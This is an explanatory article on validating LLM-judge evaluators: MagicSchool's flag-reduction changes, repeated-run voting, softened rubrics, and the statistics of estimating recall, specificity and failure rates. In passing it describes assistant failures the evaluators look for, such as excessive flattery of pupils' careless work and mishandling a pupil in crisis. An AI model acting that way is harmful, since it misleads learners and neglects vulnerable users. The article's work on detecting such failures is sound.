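MagicSchool's evaluators supply a review queue of this kind. Other software moderates MagicSchool's chats with pupils in real time, and analysts use the evaluators' flags to decide what to change in the product. Each of the 21 evaluators looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a pupil in crisis, praising poor work or cutting an answer off halfway. Over six months they produced 2.5 million verdicts, including about 140,000 flags. Rohlfs and colleagues rechecked every flag with a second model, which failed to corroborate 94% of them. The second model can also be wrong, but the team concluded that false alarms were taking up most of its analysts' attention.

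The team changed 16 of the 21 evaluators so that they flag an output only if their judge model fails it in every one of three to five runs. The software stops at the first run that passes the output, so most acceptable outputs need about one run. Outputs with split verdicts go to a separate, lower-priority list.

The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator. The evaluators had all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 before. Afterwards, 12 still did, mainly for tone, writing and teaching quality. Eight used GPT-5.4, mainly for structural and mathematical checks, and one used the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

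Finally, the team made most of the rubrics more lenient. Ten now instruct the judge model to pass anything that is a matter of opinion. Six require the failure to dominate the response. Eleven instruct the judge model to consider the response as a whole, whereas previously a single checklist item could fail it.

To test the changes, the team built two sets of synthetic cases. They used the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 2,482 difficult requests from teachers and pupils, to measure how often the evaluators raised flags. The second set had 570 responses, each with an obvious and severe failure, to check that the evaluators still caught them.

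On the first set, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 after the changes, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on these cases, so their combined specificity was about 92.4% before the changes and 99.9% after. On the severe cases, eight evaluators had missed some failures before the changes, and one had caught only 73%. Afterwards, all 21 caught every failure.

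Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but judging by their records, the rubrics seem to have mattered most. The reading-level evaluator still runs its judge model only once, yet the share of cases it flags fell from 11% to zero. The evaluator for shallow answers went from flagging 55% of cases to 0.12% with a softer rubric and five runs.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the largest group of remaining flags. The "Completeness" evaluator, which checks whether a response covers everything the user asked for, raised 20 of the 88 flags. According to the main text, manual inspection found these to be false alarms, but a note on the full results describes them as "confirmed true positives". The total of 43 real flags supports the main text. The two evaluators for malformed and cut-off responses raised 30 flags, all real, so if the 20 Completeness flags were also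 real, the total would be at least 50.

Those 30 flags also raise the overall precision considerably. Only 13 of the other 58 flags were real, a precision of 22% for the 19 evaluators that judge such things as safety, tone and teaching. The team left out five evaluators that check whether a response follows its instructions, because even the best versions it found flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases. Together, these five would have added nearly 1,500 flags to the 88.

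The team chose its final settings using the same 2,482 cases that it reports results on, so the results would probably be worse on new cases. It also audited the two sets of flags differently. People checked every flag in the second set, but the audit of the first combined human review with fixed rules, such as one that overruled flags whose explanation contradicted the verdict. Fixed rules can overrule correct flags, so the original precision may have been higher than 0.6%, though still far below 49%.

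The cases were also designed to provoke failures. If failures were ten times rarer in live traffic and the evaluators' error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 49% to about 9%. Ordinary requests might cause fewer false flags, which would partly offset that drop.

Nobody measured recall in production. Scores on the severe cases can't replace that measurement, because the team removed borderline cases and kept only those on which several judge models had also agreed. This selection made high scores more likely, and some evaluators were tested on as few as 12 cases, too few for a perfect score to prove much. The study gives good evidence that MagicSchool's analysts now see far fewer false alarms, but very little evidence about how many moderate failures they no longer see.

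### What repeated runs can and cannot remove

Requiring every run to agree removes a false flag only if the judge model's verdict varies from run to run. If the model flags an acceptable answer with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, k runs will all flag it with probability pᵏ. For an answer the model flags one time in five, five runs will all agree on the flag about once in 3,000 attempts. If the model misreads an answer the same way every time, all five runs will still flag it.

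Suppose 500 of the shop's 999 false flags come from answers that the judge model always wrongly flags, and the other 499 come from answers that it flags one time in five. Requiring five runs to agree before flagging an answer would remove nearly all of the 499. But precision would rise only from 8% to 15% at best, because the 500 systematic errors would remain.

Judge models seem to be unstable on some items and very consistent on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, about 14% of the choices differed from the model's usual one. But each model was completely consistent on about a third of the questions, and on another 28% it departed from its usual choice more than a fifth of the time. The answers in each pair were deliberately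 close in quality, so choices in clearer cases should be more stable.

At MagicSchool, about 60% of flags on three critical checks remained when the team ran the same rubric three times instead of once. Far fewer would have remained if most of the flags had come from random variation, so the judge model was probably repeating the same mistakes.

Some judge models hardly vary. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Perplexity's Decider, one of their decision models, twice on about a tenth of their material, a few minutes apart. The verdicts and probabilities matched in every case, yet the model was wrong on about a quarter of the yes-or-no criteria for health advice. Repeated runs would not have corrected any of those errors. *The Stability Trap* (2026), which tests automated audits of whether outputs follow instructions, also treats consistency and correctness as separate properties.

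Requiring every run to agree also filters out some real failures. If the judge model flags a particular failure 95% of the time, five independent runs will all flag it only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and three runs will all flag it 86% of the time. If the model flags a failure 90% of the time, five runs will all flag it 59% of the time.

An evaluator with an average recall of 95% may lose less recall than this. If it always catches 95 failures in 100 and always misses the other five, repeating the runs doesn't change its recall. Recall after five independent runs will therefore be between 77% and 95%, depending on how the misses are spread across failures. The shop can measure this by running its judge model five times on each labelled failure.

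The lost recall sometimes costs more than the false alarms did. Each real failure that is no longer caught costs the shop $17 (the $20 it would have saved, minus the $3 check). If the judge model flags each failure 90% of the time, switching from one run to five loses 31 of the 90 failures caught each day, which costs about $530. At 99.9% specificity, removing all 100 false flags would save only $300, so the shop should keep the single run. At 99%, switching is worthwhile if it removes at least 180 of the 999 false flags.

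Using several judge models helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

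Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 votes. The test deliberately included many items that people dispute, so agreement may be more reliable on clearer questions.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make the errors more independent. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised the reasoning effort of their three language models, the models repeated 97% of the most confident errors made by Jev, the other decision model, about the same share as before. Voting among the judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best one. MagicSchool considered combining different models but decided that the small gain wasn't worth the extra work of maintaining them.

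### Whether softer rubrics redefine failure

The softer rubrics probably did the most to reduce MagicSchool's flags, so it matters whether they made the evaluators more accurate or only changed what the company counts as a failure. A single edit can do both, as the rubric for excessive praise shows.

The old version failed any response with three clearly excessive praise phrases close together. In practice, the judge model also failed responses with several useful remarks such as "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second." MagicSchool wants its assistants to give this kind of feedback, so those flags were mistakes, and removing them made the evaluator more accurate.

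The new version fails a response only if the judge model can quote the praise, finds it clearly excessive on a first careful read, and considers it the main substance of the response. The response must also fit one of four types of flattery. The type that covers repeated praise now requires five phrases, up from three, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

A response with four empty compliments would have failed under the old rule but can now pass. MagicSchool's own descriptions of severe failures include a response that gives a young pupil four sentences of unearned praise for careless work. Four is too few to break the new rule on repeated praise, although the response could still fail for its empty opening compliment. A drop in flags doesn't show that four compliments are acceptable, because that depends on what teachers and pupils need.

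The shop can tell the two effects apart by keeping the labels fixed while the rubric changes. Before softening a rubric, it could have the head of customer service label a sample of answers, including some that the old rubric fails and the new one passes. If the head already marked those answers acceptable, the new rubric is more accurate. If the head now wants to relabel them, the standard has changed, and the failure rates from before and after aren't comparable.

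In its audit, MagicSchool judged 99.4% of the old flags to be false, so most of the fall in flags was probably a real improvement. But nobody labelled the unflagged outputs among the 2,482 cases, so the audit can't show which failures both versions missed.

Some kinds of softening are much riskier than others. If the shop required a failure to dominate the whole answer before the evaluator flagged it, the evaluator would pass the reply that promised a refund within 60 days, because everything else in it was fine. MagicSchool added this requirement only to its evaluators for praise, reading level, depth, argument and writing, not to those in its critical category, such as pupil safety and factual accuracy.

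A company can reasonably lower a standard if it does so openly. Google describes a period when the team behind its Bigtable database got so many alerts that it often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its speed target, turned off email alerts and used the time it gained to fix the underlying faults. It had no reason to mistake the drop in alerts for a faster database.

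A team can often repair a few criteria instead of softening the whole rubric. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge model's 85 errors. If most of the shop's false flags come from correct refusals that don't explain how to start a return, the shop can rewrite the criterion about starting a return and keep the one about the refund period just as strict.

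## How many human-labelled outputs are needed, and which ones

The shop's evaluator caught 80 of the 100 failures that staff found among 1,000 answers. With a different 1,000 answers, it might have caught 74% or 85% of the failures. The measured recall of 80% is therefore an estimate, and its likely error depends on how many failures staff labelled.

*Clopper–Pearson limits*, also called exact limits, give a range for a proportion like this. The lower limit, here 71%, is the recall at which an evaluator would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 80 or more of 100 failures. The upper limit, here 87%, is the recall at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 80 or fewer. Specificity has a narrower range, 93% to 96%, because staff labelled 900 acceptable answers. But for a shop that sends 100,000 answers a day, even that range means about 3,700 to 6,600 false flags a day.

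Published validations are often about this precise or worse. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which covers medical questions about images, GPT-5-mini agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 answers (confidence interval 92.9% to 98.6%). Rerunning the same judge model with the same rubric changed 5.5% of its verdicts. With only 200 answers, the paper could not distinguish the effect of rewording the rubric from this run-to-run variation.

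### When the evaluator makes no mistakes

If staff label n answers acceptable and the evaluator flags none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false-flag rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate f at which the probability of no flags, (1 − f)ⁿ, equals 0.05. With 300 acceptable answers and no flags, the false-flag rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable answers with no flags.

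The same reasoning applies to recall. An evaluator with a recall of 90% would catch 29 failures in a row 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so 29 failures without a miss are just enough to show that recall is above 90%. The shop needs 46 failures if the evaluator misses one, and 61 if it misses two. These counts use one-sided 95% limits. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the 29 to 36.

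MagicSchool's perfect scores on severe failures came from sets of 12 to 79 cases. Rohlfs and colleagues give two-sided confidence intervals with lower limits of 73.5% for the smallest set and 95.4% for the largest, so an evaluator with a perfect score on 12 cases could still miss a quarter of such failures. The statistics package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a correction that does not account for this uncertainty and treats 100% agreement with the human labels as proof of a perfect judge.

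Twenty-nine failures is also too few to plan for, because an evaluator whose true recall is 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. The shop would usually fail to show that such an evaluator's recall is above 90%. For an 80% chance of showing this, it needs about 180 failures, of which the evaluator may miss at most 11. Specificity is similarly hard to show, since an evaluator that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 2,000 would get through 3,000 of them without a false flag only 22% of the time.

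### Random samples contain few failures

If 0.1% of answers are failures, staff would have to read about 29,000 random answers to find 29 failures on average, which would take more than 480 hours at a minute each. A sample of that size would contain fewer than 29 failures almost half the time. To be 95% sure of finding at least 29, staff would need to read about 38,000 answers.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows why recall is much harder to measure than accuracy. To estimate an accuracy A to within a margin w, the number of random outputs needed is proportional to A(1 − A)/w². For a recall R, it is proportional to R(1 − R)/(w²b), where b is the base rate of failures, because only the failures in the sample provide information about recall. Measuring an accuracy of 95% to within five points takes about 73 random outputs, however rare the failures are. Measuring a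 recall of 80% to within five points takes about 246 failures, which means about 2,460 random outputs at a base rate of 10% and 246,000 at 0.1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a labelled set drawn at random, which leaves the number of failures in it to chance. If 0.1% of outputs are failures, 82% of random samples of 200 would contain none. Samples of 50 to 100, the size suggested for replacement tests, would contain none even more often.

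### Labelling only the flagged outputs

Staff already read the answers the evaluator flags, but labelling only those answers measures its precision and not how many failures it misses. With 99% specificity and 90% recall, 90 of the day's 1,089 flags are real failures, so precision is 8%.

Labelling only the flagged answers does not measure recall. Recall is 90% if the 98,911 answers that passed include 10 failures, but 10% if they include 810. The labels on the flagged answers would be the same in both cases, no matter how many were collected.

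Even a random sample of 3,000 passed answers can leave recall uncertain. If staff find no failures in the sample, up to 0.1% of the passed answers could still be failures, which is about 99 a day, so recall could be as low as 48%. If staff pooled all their labels, they would calculate a recall of 100%, because all 90 failures they had found were flagged. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of mistake in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* as *verification bias*, which arises when the method of choosing outputs to check affects which errors people can see. The remedy is to sample at random within each group and weight each group's result by its share of all outputs.

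The weights can have a large effect. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis agents, people checked 225 answers that the judge model had passed and 225 that it had failed, and found 22 wrong answers among the passes and 9 correct ones among the fails. The judge model therefore caught 216 of the 238 wrong answers in this sample, a recall of 91%, but the sample was designed to be half fails. If the judge model passed 90% of all answers, with the same error rates among passes and among fails, its recall would be 52% and its precision would still be 96%.

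Labels on flagged answers give a good estimate of specificity when failures are rare. The shop's 999 false flags are about 1.0% of the acceptable answers whether the evaluator missed 10 failures or 810. So the shop can run the evaluator on 3,000 random answers and label only the few it flags, rather than all 3,000, because an answer that passes can't be a false flag.

### Looking where failures are likely

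To measure recall, the shop needs a way to find failures that doesn't depend on the evaluator's verdict. One option is to *oversample* suspicious outputs, making them more likely to be selected, and then count each one for less. An output with a one-in-two chance of being selected counts as two outputs, and one with a one-in-100 chance counts as 100.

Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from another model. Every item can be selected, including items without a score. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. A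 language model labels most of the items at Pinterest, but the sampling works the same way when people label them.

The risk score doesn't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor score makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still decide every label. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed right on average.

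Favouring risky items too strongly widens the interval, though. Using the unmodified risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide. Suppose a risk score puts 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 answers in a high-risk group that contains 80 of the day's 100 failures. Staff label 2,000 of these, each standing for 2.5 answers, and 1,000 of the other 95,000, each standing for 95. They can expect to find about 32 failures in the high-risk group, compared with three in a random sample of 3,000. But each failure they find outside that group adds 95 to the estimated total, so finding one more or one fewer there changes the estimate a lot.

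If the evaluator caught 29 of the 32 high-risk failures and the low-risk sample contains none, its estimated recall is 91%. But about one in five low-risk samples of this size will contain a failure. That one failure would count for more in the estimate than all 32 high-risk failures, and if the evaluator missed it, estimated recall would fall to 41%. Even when the sample contains no failures, the 95,000 low-risk outputs could include as many as 285. Oversampling high-risk outputs gives a much better estimate for the same amount of labelling, but it can't prove that the evaluator misses few failures among the sparsely sampled low-risk outputs.

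The gains also vary by dataset. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined grouping with oversampling to estimate a classifier's error rate. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. On breast cancer data, oversampling with a badly matched score was no better than random sampling, but adding groups raised the gain to 1.65 times.

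The shop should base its risk score on signs of trouble that depend less on the evaluator, such as a customer asking the same question again or an answer mentioning a number that isn't on the policy page. If it relied on the evaluator's confidence instead, failures that the evaluator confidently passed would fall into the low-risk group, where each one is unlikely to be selected for human labelling.

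### Complaints and written cases

Complaints are valuable because they don't depend on the evaluator. A justified complaint about an answer that passed proves that the evaluator missed a failure. But people don't complain about failures at random. The customer who was wrongly told that refunds last 60 days will complain only if the shop later refuses to refund the kettle. An evaluator that catches 18 of 20 failures that customers complained about has a recall of 90% on that kind of failure, but its recall on other kinds is unknown. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with how often people saw violating content.

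Written cases can cover failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. MagicSchool wrote its cases because the real failures happened too rarely to measure. For self-harm, abuse and domestic violence, the team had to write cases largely by hand because commercial models refused to produce realistic examples. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that sets of written cases may underrepresent contested or culturally specific failures. Writers can include only the failures they have thought of, and they tend to make those failures clear-cut.

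| Outputs that staff label | Precision | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all outputs | Yes, but it contains few flags | Yes | Yes, but it contains few failures |
| Flagged outputs only | Yes | Nearly, if failures are rare | No |
| Oversampled by risk score and reweighted | Yes | Yes | Yes, with care over large weights |
| Complaints | No | No | Only for failures people complain about |
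| Written cases | No | Only for the kinds written | Only for the kinds written |

Deliberately hard cases are better for finding an evaluator's weaknesses, but estimating its agreement with people on the usual mix of cases requires a sample that keeps that mix. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested judge models on both kinds of sample. The hard sample included many cases on which models had disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with people on 87% of the hard sample and 94% of the ordinary one, while a smaller model agreed with them on 67% and 79%.

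### Whether the evaluator can save labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that teams rarely justify the size of their validation samples, and gives a formula for a related problem. A team wants the average human verdict on a large set of outputs, but people can label only some of them. The evaluator's verdicts on the rest can make up part of the difference. The number of human labels needed is

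n = N / [1 + (N/n\* − 1)/(1 − R²)]

where N is the number of outputs the evaluator judges, n\* is the number of labels needed without it, and R² is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones (R here is not recall). If n\* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, then 65 labels are enough. However large N becomes, the share of labels saved can't exceed R².

For rare failures, R² can be very low even when the evaluator seems good. If 0.1% of outputs fail and the evaluator catches 90% of those failures, R² is 0.43 at a specificity of 99.9% but only 0.07 at 99%. Using the evaluator could therefore reduce the number of human labels the shop needs by at most 43% in the first case and 7% in the second. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found worthwhile gains when R² was about 0.4 or higher. At 0.4, each human label combined with the evaluator's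 scores is as informative as about 1.5 human labels alone.

Choi and colleagues asked when measuring a judge's error rates and correcting for them takes fewer human labels than having people label the outputs directly. They paired eight models as judges and test-takers on a set of multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairs saved any labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as labelling the answers directly. On a harder set with images, none of the 56 pairs saved labels. These comparisons also leave out the effort of finding enough failures to measure the error rates.

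A set of labels that is ideal for estimating the failure rate can be almost useless for measuring recall. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the best mix for estimating the failure rate in the shop's first sample, which has a base rate of 10%, is about five acceptable answers to each failure. With a base rate of 0.1%, 99% specificity and 90% recall, the ratio rises to about 330 to one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. A shop that sends a ticket for every flag also wants to know how many failures it misses, so it needs far more labelled failures than the best mix for estimating the failure rate provides.

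### What makes a validation look too good

All of these calculations assume that the labels are a fair test. Often they are not, and a larger sample won't help.

Tuning on the test labels is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the shop tries 20 wordings of its rubric on the same 50 failures, and each wording has a true recall of 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will seem to catch about 90% by luck. The shop should therefore choose the rubric, prompt and threshold on one set of labels and measure the result once on another, called a *held-out* set. If it changes the rubric after seeing the result, the next test needs new labels, because the held-out set has become part of the tuning.

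A held-out set also has to be large enough to be informative. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used a program to tune a judge on 20 labelled samples, then tested it on 10 others. Average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On ten samples, this amounts to roughly one half-point change per criterion, which could easily be chance.

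Raters who see the evaluator's verdict tend to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers tag themes in quotes from community discussions, with five people labelling each quote. The same GPT-4 tags had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the majority labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect, and the suggestions did not make them faster. The task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so the effect may be smaller when the head of customer service checks a refund period.

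Some validations still show raters the verdict because it is less work for them. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly-detection assistants, had five experts mark whether they agreed with GPT-5's score and explanation for each of 370 answers. The paper acknowledges that blind scoring reduces the bias from seeing the verdict but describes it as too laborious. Its experts had not helped to prepare the questions, but the score they saw could still influence them. Morabito and colleagues hid both the judge's scores and the name of the model that wrote each output. For the shop, blind labelling also means mixing passed answers in with the flagged ones, since staff who know that every answer was flagged effectively know the verdict.

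Near-duplicates make a sample seem larger than it is. If 29 wrong answers all come from one outdated policy page, an evaluator that catches the first will probably catch the others, so the shop learns little more than it would from one failure. Sixty failures in 12 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the evaluator's results within a group, give about as much information as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent failures. Duplicates also spoil a held-out set if some copies end up among the tuning labels. Keeping all the answers that share a cause, such as a policy page or a product, on the same side of the split reduces this risk.

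An evaluator can have high average agreement with human labels and still miss the failures that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty items in a grammar benchmark. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%.

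Agreement also varies between criteria and between kinds of output. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, weighted kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across criteria. Morabito and colleagues found that their judge matched human raters more closely on work produced with Claude models than on work with GPT models, which would distort any comparison between the two.

Each user group needs enough labelled failures to measure the evaluator's recall for that group. Suppose the shop has 100 labelled failures, 90 in English and 10 in Spanish, and the evaluator catches 86 of the English ones and 4 of the Spanish ones. Overall recall is 90%, but recall in Spanish is 40%, with confidence limits of 12% and 74%, so the shop has good reason to worry but can't tell how bad the problem is. Showing a recall above 90% in each of five languages would take at least 145 failures, 29 per language, and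 most random samples would contain very few failures in the less common languages. MagicSchool has not broken down its evaluators' errors by user group, and Rohlfs and colleagues say they don't know whether the evaluators for reading level and writing style put pupils who are still learning English at a disadvantage.

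## Setting alerts on an estimated failure rate

A rate alert can work despite many wrong flags, but the share of outputs an evaluator flags can differ from the share that failed. Suppose 2% of the shop's answers are failures, and its evaluator has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 answers, the evaluator flags 160 of the 200 failures and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable answers. The dashboard shows 6.5% of answers flagged, more than three times the true failure rate.

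If failures then double to 4%, the evaluator flags 320 failures and 480 acceptable answers, or 8.0% of the total. A manager who reads the flagged share as a failure rate will think failures have risen by about a quarter.

### From flags to failures

With b for the base rate of failures, R for recall and S for specificity, the flagged share f is the correct flags plus the false ones:

f = bR + (1 − b)(1 − S)

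Collecting the terms that contain b gives

f = (1 − S) + bJ

where J is Youden's J, or R + S − 1. The first part, 1 − S, is the share the evaluator would flag if there were no failures at all. For the shop, that is 5%. J is 0.75, so each extra point of failures adds only three-quarters of a point to the flagged share. This is why a two-point rise in failures looks like a rise of 1.5 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the flagged share is higher than the true failure rate when failures are rare and lower when they are common. For the shop's evaluator, the two are equal only when 20% of answers are failures.

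Solving the equation for b gives the true rate:

b = (f + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models. For the shop, a flagged share of 8.0% gives an estimated failure rate of (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, or 4%.

The correction is accurate only if it uses the evaluator's current error rates. Suppose failures stay at 2% but specificity slips from 95% to 93%. Out of 10,000 answers, the evaluator now flags 160 failures and 686 acceptable answers, about 8.5% of the total. Correcting this figure with the old specificity gives an estimated failure rate of 4.6%, so an alert set at 4% would go off even though the assistant is no worse.

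Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. Fiedler counts correct answers as positives, but with failures as positives it becomes

error = [b × (change in recall) − (1 − b) × (change in specificity)] / (old J)

When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate is far more sensitive to changes in specificity than to changes in recall. At a failure rate of 2%, a two-point fall in specificity raises the shop's estimate by 2.6 points, while a ten-point fall in recall lowers it by less than 0.3 points. A rise in specificity can also hide a real increase in failures. If a release doubled failures to 4% but also made good answers easier to recognise, so that specificity rose to 96.6%, the flagged share would stay at about 6.5%.

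### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Even if the error rates haven't changed, the shop knows them only from a sample. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which has three parts:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + b²R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − b)²S(1 − S)/m₀] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the evaluator has judged, m₁ is the number of labelled failures and m₀ is the number of labelled acceptable answers. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluator judges more answers. The other two are calibration error, which shrinks only when people label more answers. Dividing by J² enlarges all three terms.

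Suppose the shop runs the evaluator on all 100,000 of a day's answers, having estimated its error rates from the original 100 failures and 900 acceptable answers. If the corrected failure rate is 2%, its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.9%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 900 answers, so judging a million answers would barely narrow the interval. To estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point, the shop would need to measure specificity on about 19,000 acceptable answers. With a random sample of that size, staff would have to read only the answers the evaluator flags, about 1,200 of them.

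Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, ran into this problem when they measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 23,642 pairs of criticisms, one by a person and one by an AI, and judged 7.5% of the pairs to be the same. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it had recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. After correction for these errors, the rate was 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. If GPT-5.4 had made one false match in the labelled set instead of three, the corrected rate would have been 7.5%, and with five it would have been 2.7%.

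Medical surveys have the same weakness when a disease is rare. An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, estimated that 1.2% of people had been infected, before adjusting for demographics. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the test's specificity was about 99.5% but could have been as low as 98.8%. At 98.8%, false positives alone would make up about 1.2% of all tests. In one reanalysis, the range for the infection rate started at zero.

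The corrected rate can be negative. If the shop's evaluator flagged 4.5% of answers one day, the formula would give a failure rate of −0.7%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say this happens often, and also criticise the usual practice of treating a test's error rates as known. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. One of the judge's error rates for films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for films were negative. Kim and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, but on a dashboard it is better to show that the calculation has failed, because readers could take a zero to mean that there were no failures.

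An alert threshold should allow for calibration error too. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) design a test for showing that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags, then move it to allow for both kinds of error. A 4% limit on the shop's failures corresponds to a flagged share of 8.0%. With its present labels and 100,000 answers, the shop could conclude that failures are below 4% only if the flagged share were under 6.8%. The same calculation in the other direction would let it conclude that failures are above 4% only if the flagged share were over 9.2%. If the share fell between 6.8% and 9.2%, the shop couldn't tell whether failures were above or below its limit.

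If the shop knew its evaluator's error rates exactly, the uncertain range would shrink to between 7.9% and 8.1%. Feng and colleagues call the precision lost by estimating those rates the "Oracle Gap", and they found it in every practical method they tried.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts from the human labels instead of the flags. A refined version, *PPI++*, works like this:

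1. Staff label a random sample of the current answers and calculate the share that failed.
2. The evaluator judges both the sample and the rest of the answers.
3. If it flags a larger share of the sample than of the rest, the sample probably contains more failures than usual, so the human figure should come down a little. If it flags a smaller share, the figure should go up.
4. A weight, λ, determines how far to move it.

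As a formula,

estimate = (failure rate in the sample) + λ × (flagged share of the rest − flagged share of the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves the evaluator out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. When far more answers are unlabelled than labelled, the best weight, λ, is the failure rate among flagged answers minus the failure rate among passed ones. At 2% failures, about 24.6% of the shop's flagged answers and 0.4% of its passed ones are failures, so λ is about 0.24. If staff find 24 failures in 1,000 random answers, and the evaluator flags 7.5% of those answers but 6.5% of the unlabelled ones, the estimate is 2.4% − 0.24 × (7.5% − 6.5%), or about 2.2%.

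If the evaluator is poor, λ falls towards zero and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its estimate becomes less precise as the evaluator gets worse. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples and randomly chosen labels, even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the evaluator is perfect. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original PPI. When recall and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

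They found the same on real data, in which people had chosen between answers from Claude Opus 4 and from three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and 10% of the human choices served as labels. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. With Rogan–Gladen it was 76 to 96 points wide, and a 96-point interval excludes almost no possible win rates.

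But these comparisons assume that the labels come from the same period as the answers. The table shows what happens if the shop's staff label 1,000 random answers while the failure rate is 2%, and the shop keeps using those labels after the rate rises to 4%.

| Method | Margin of error while failures are at 2% | Average estimate once failures reach 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 points | 2.0% |
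| PPI++ | ±0.8 points | 2.4% |
| Original PPI | ±1.4 points | 3.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.9 points | 4.0% |

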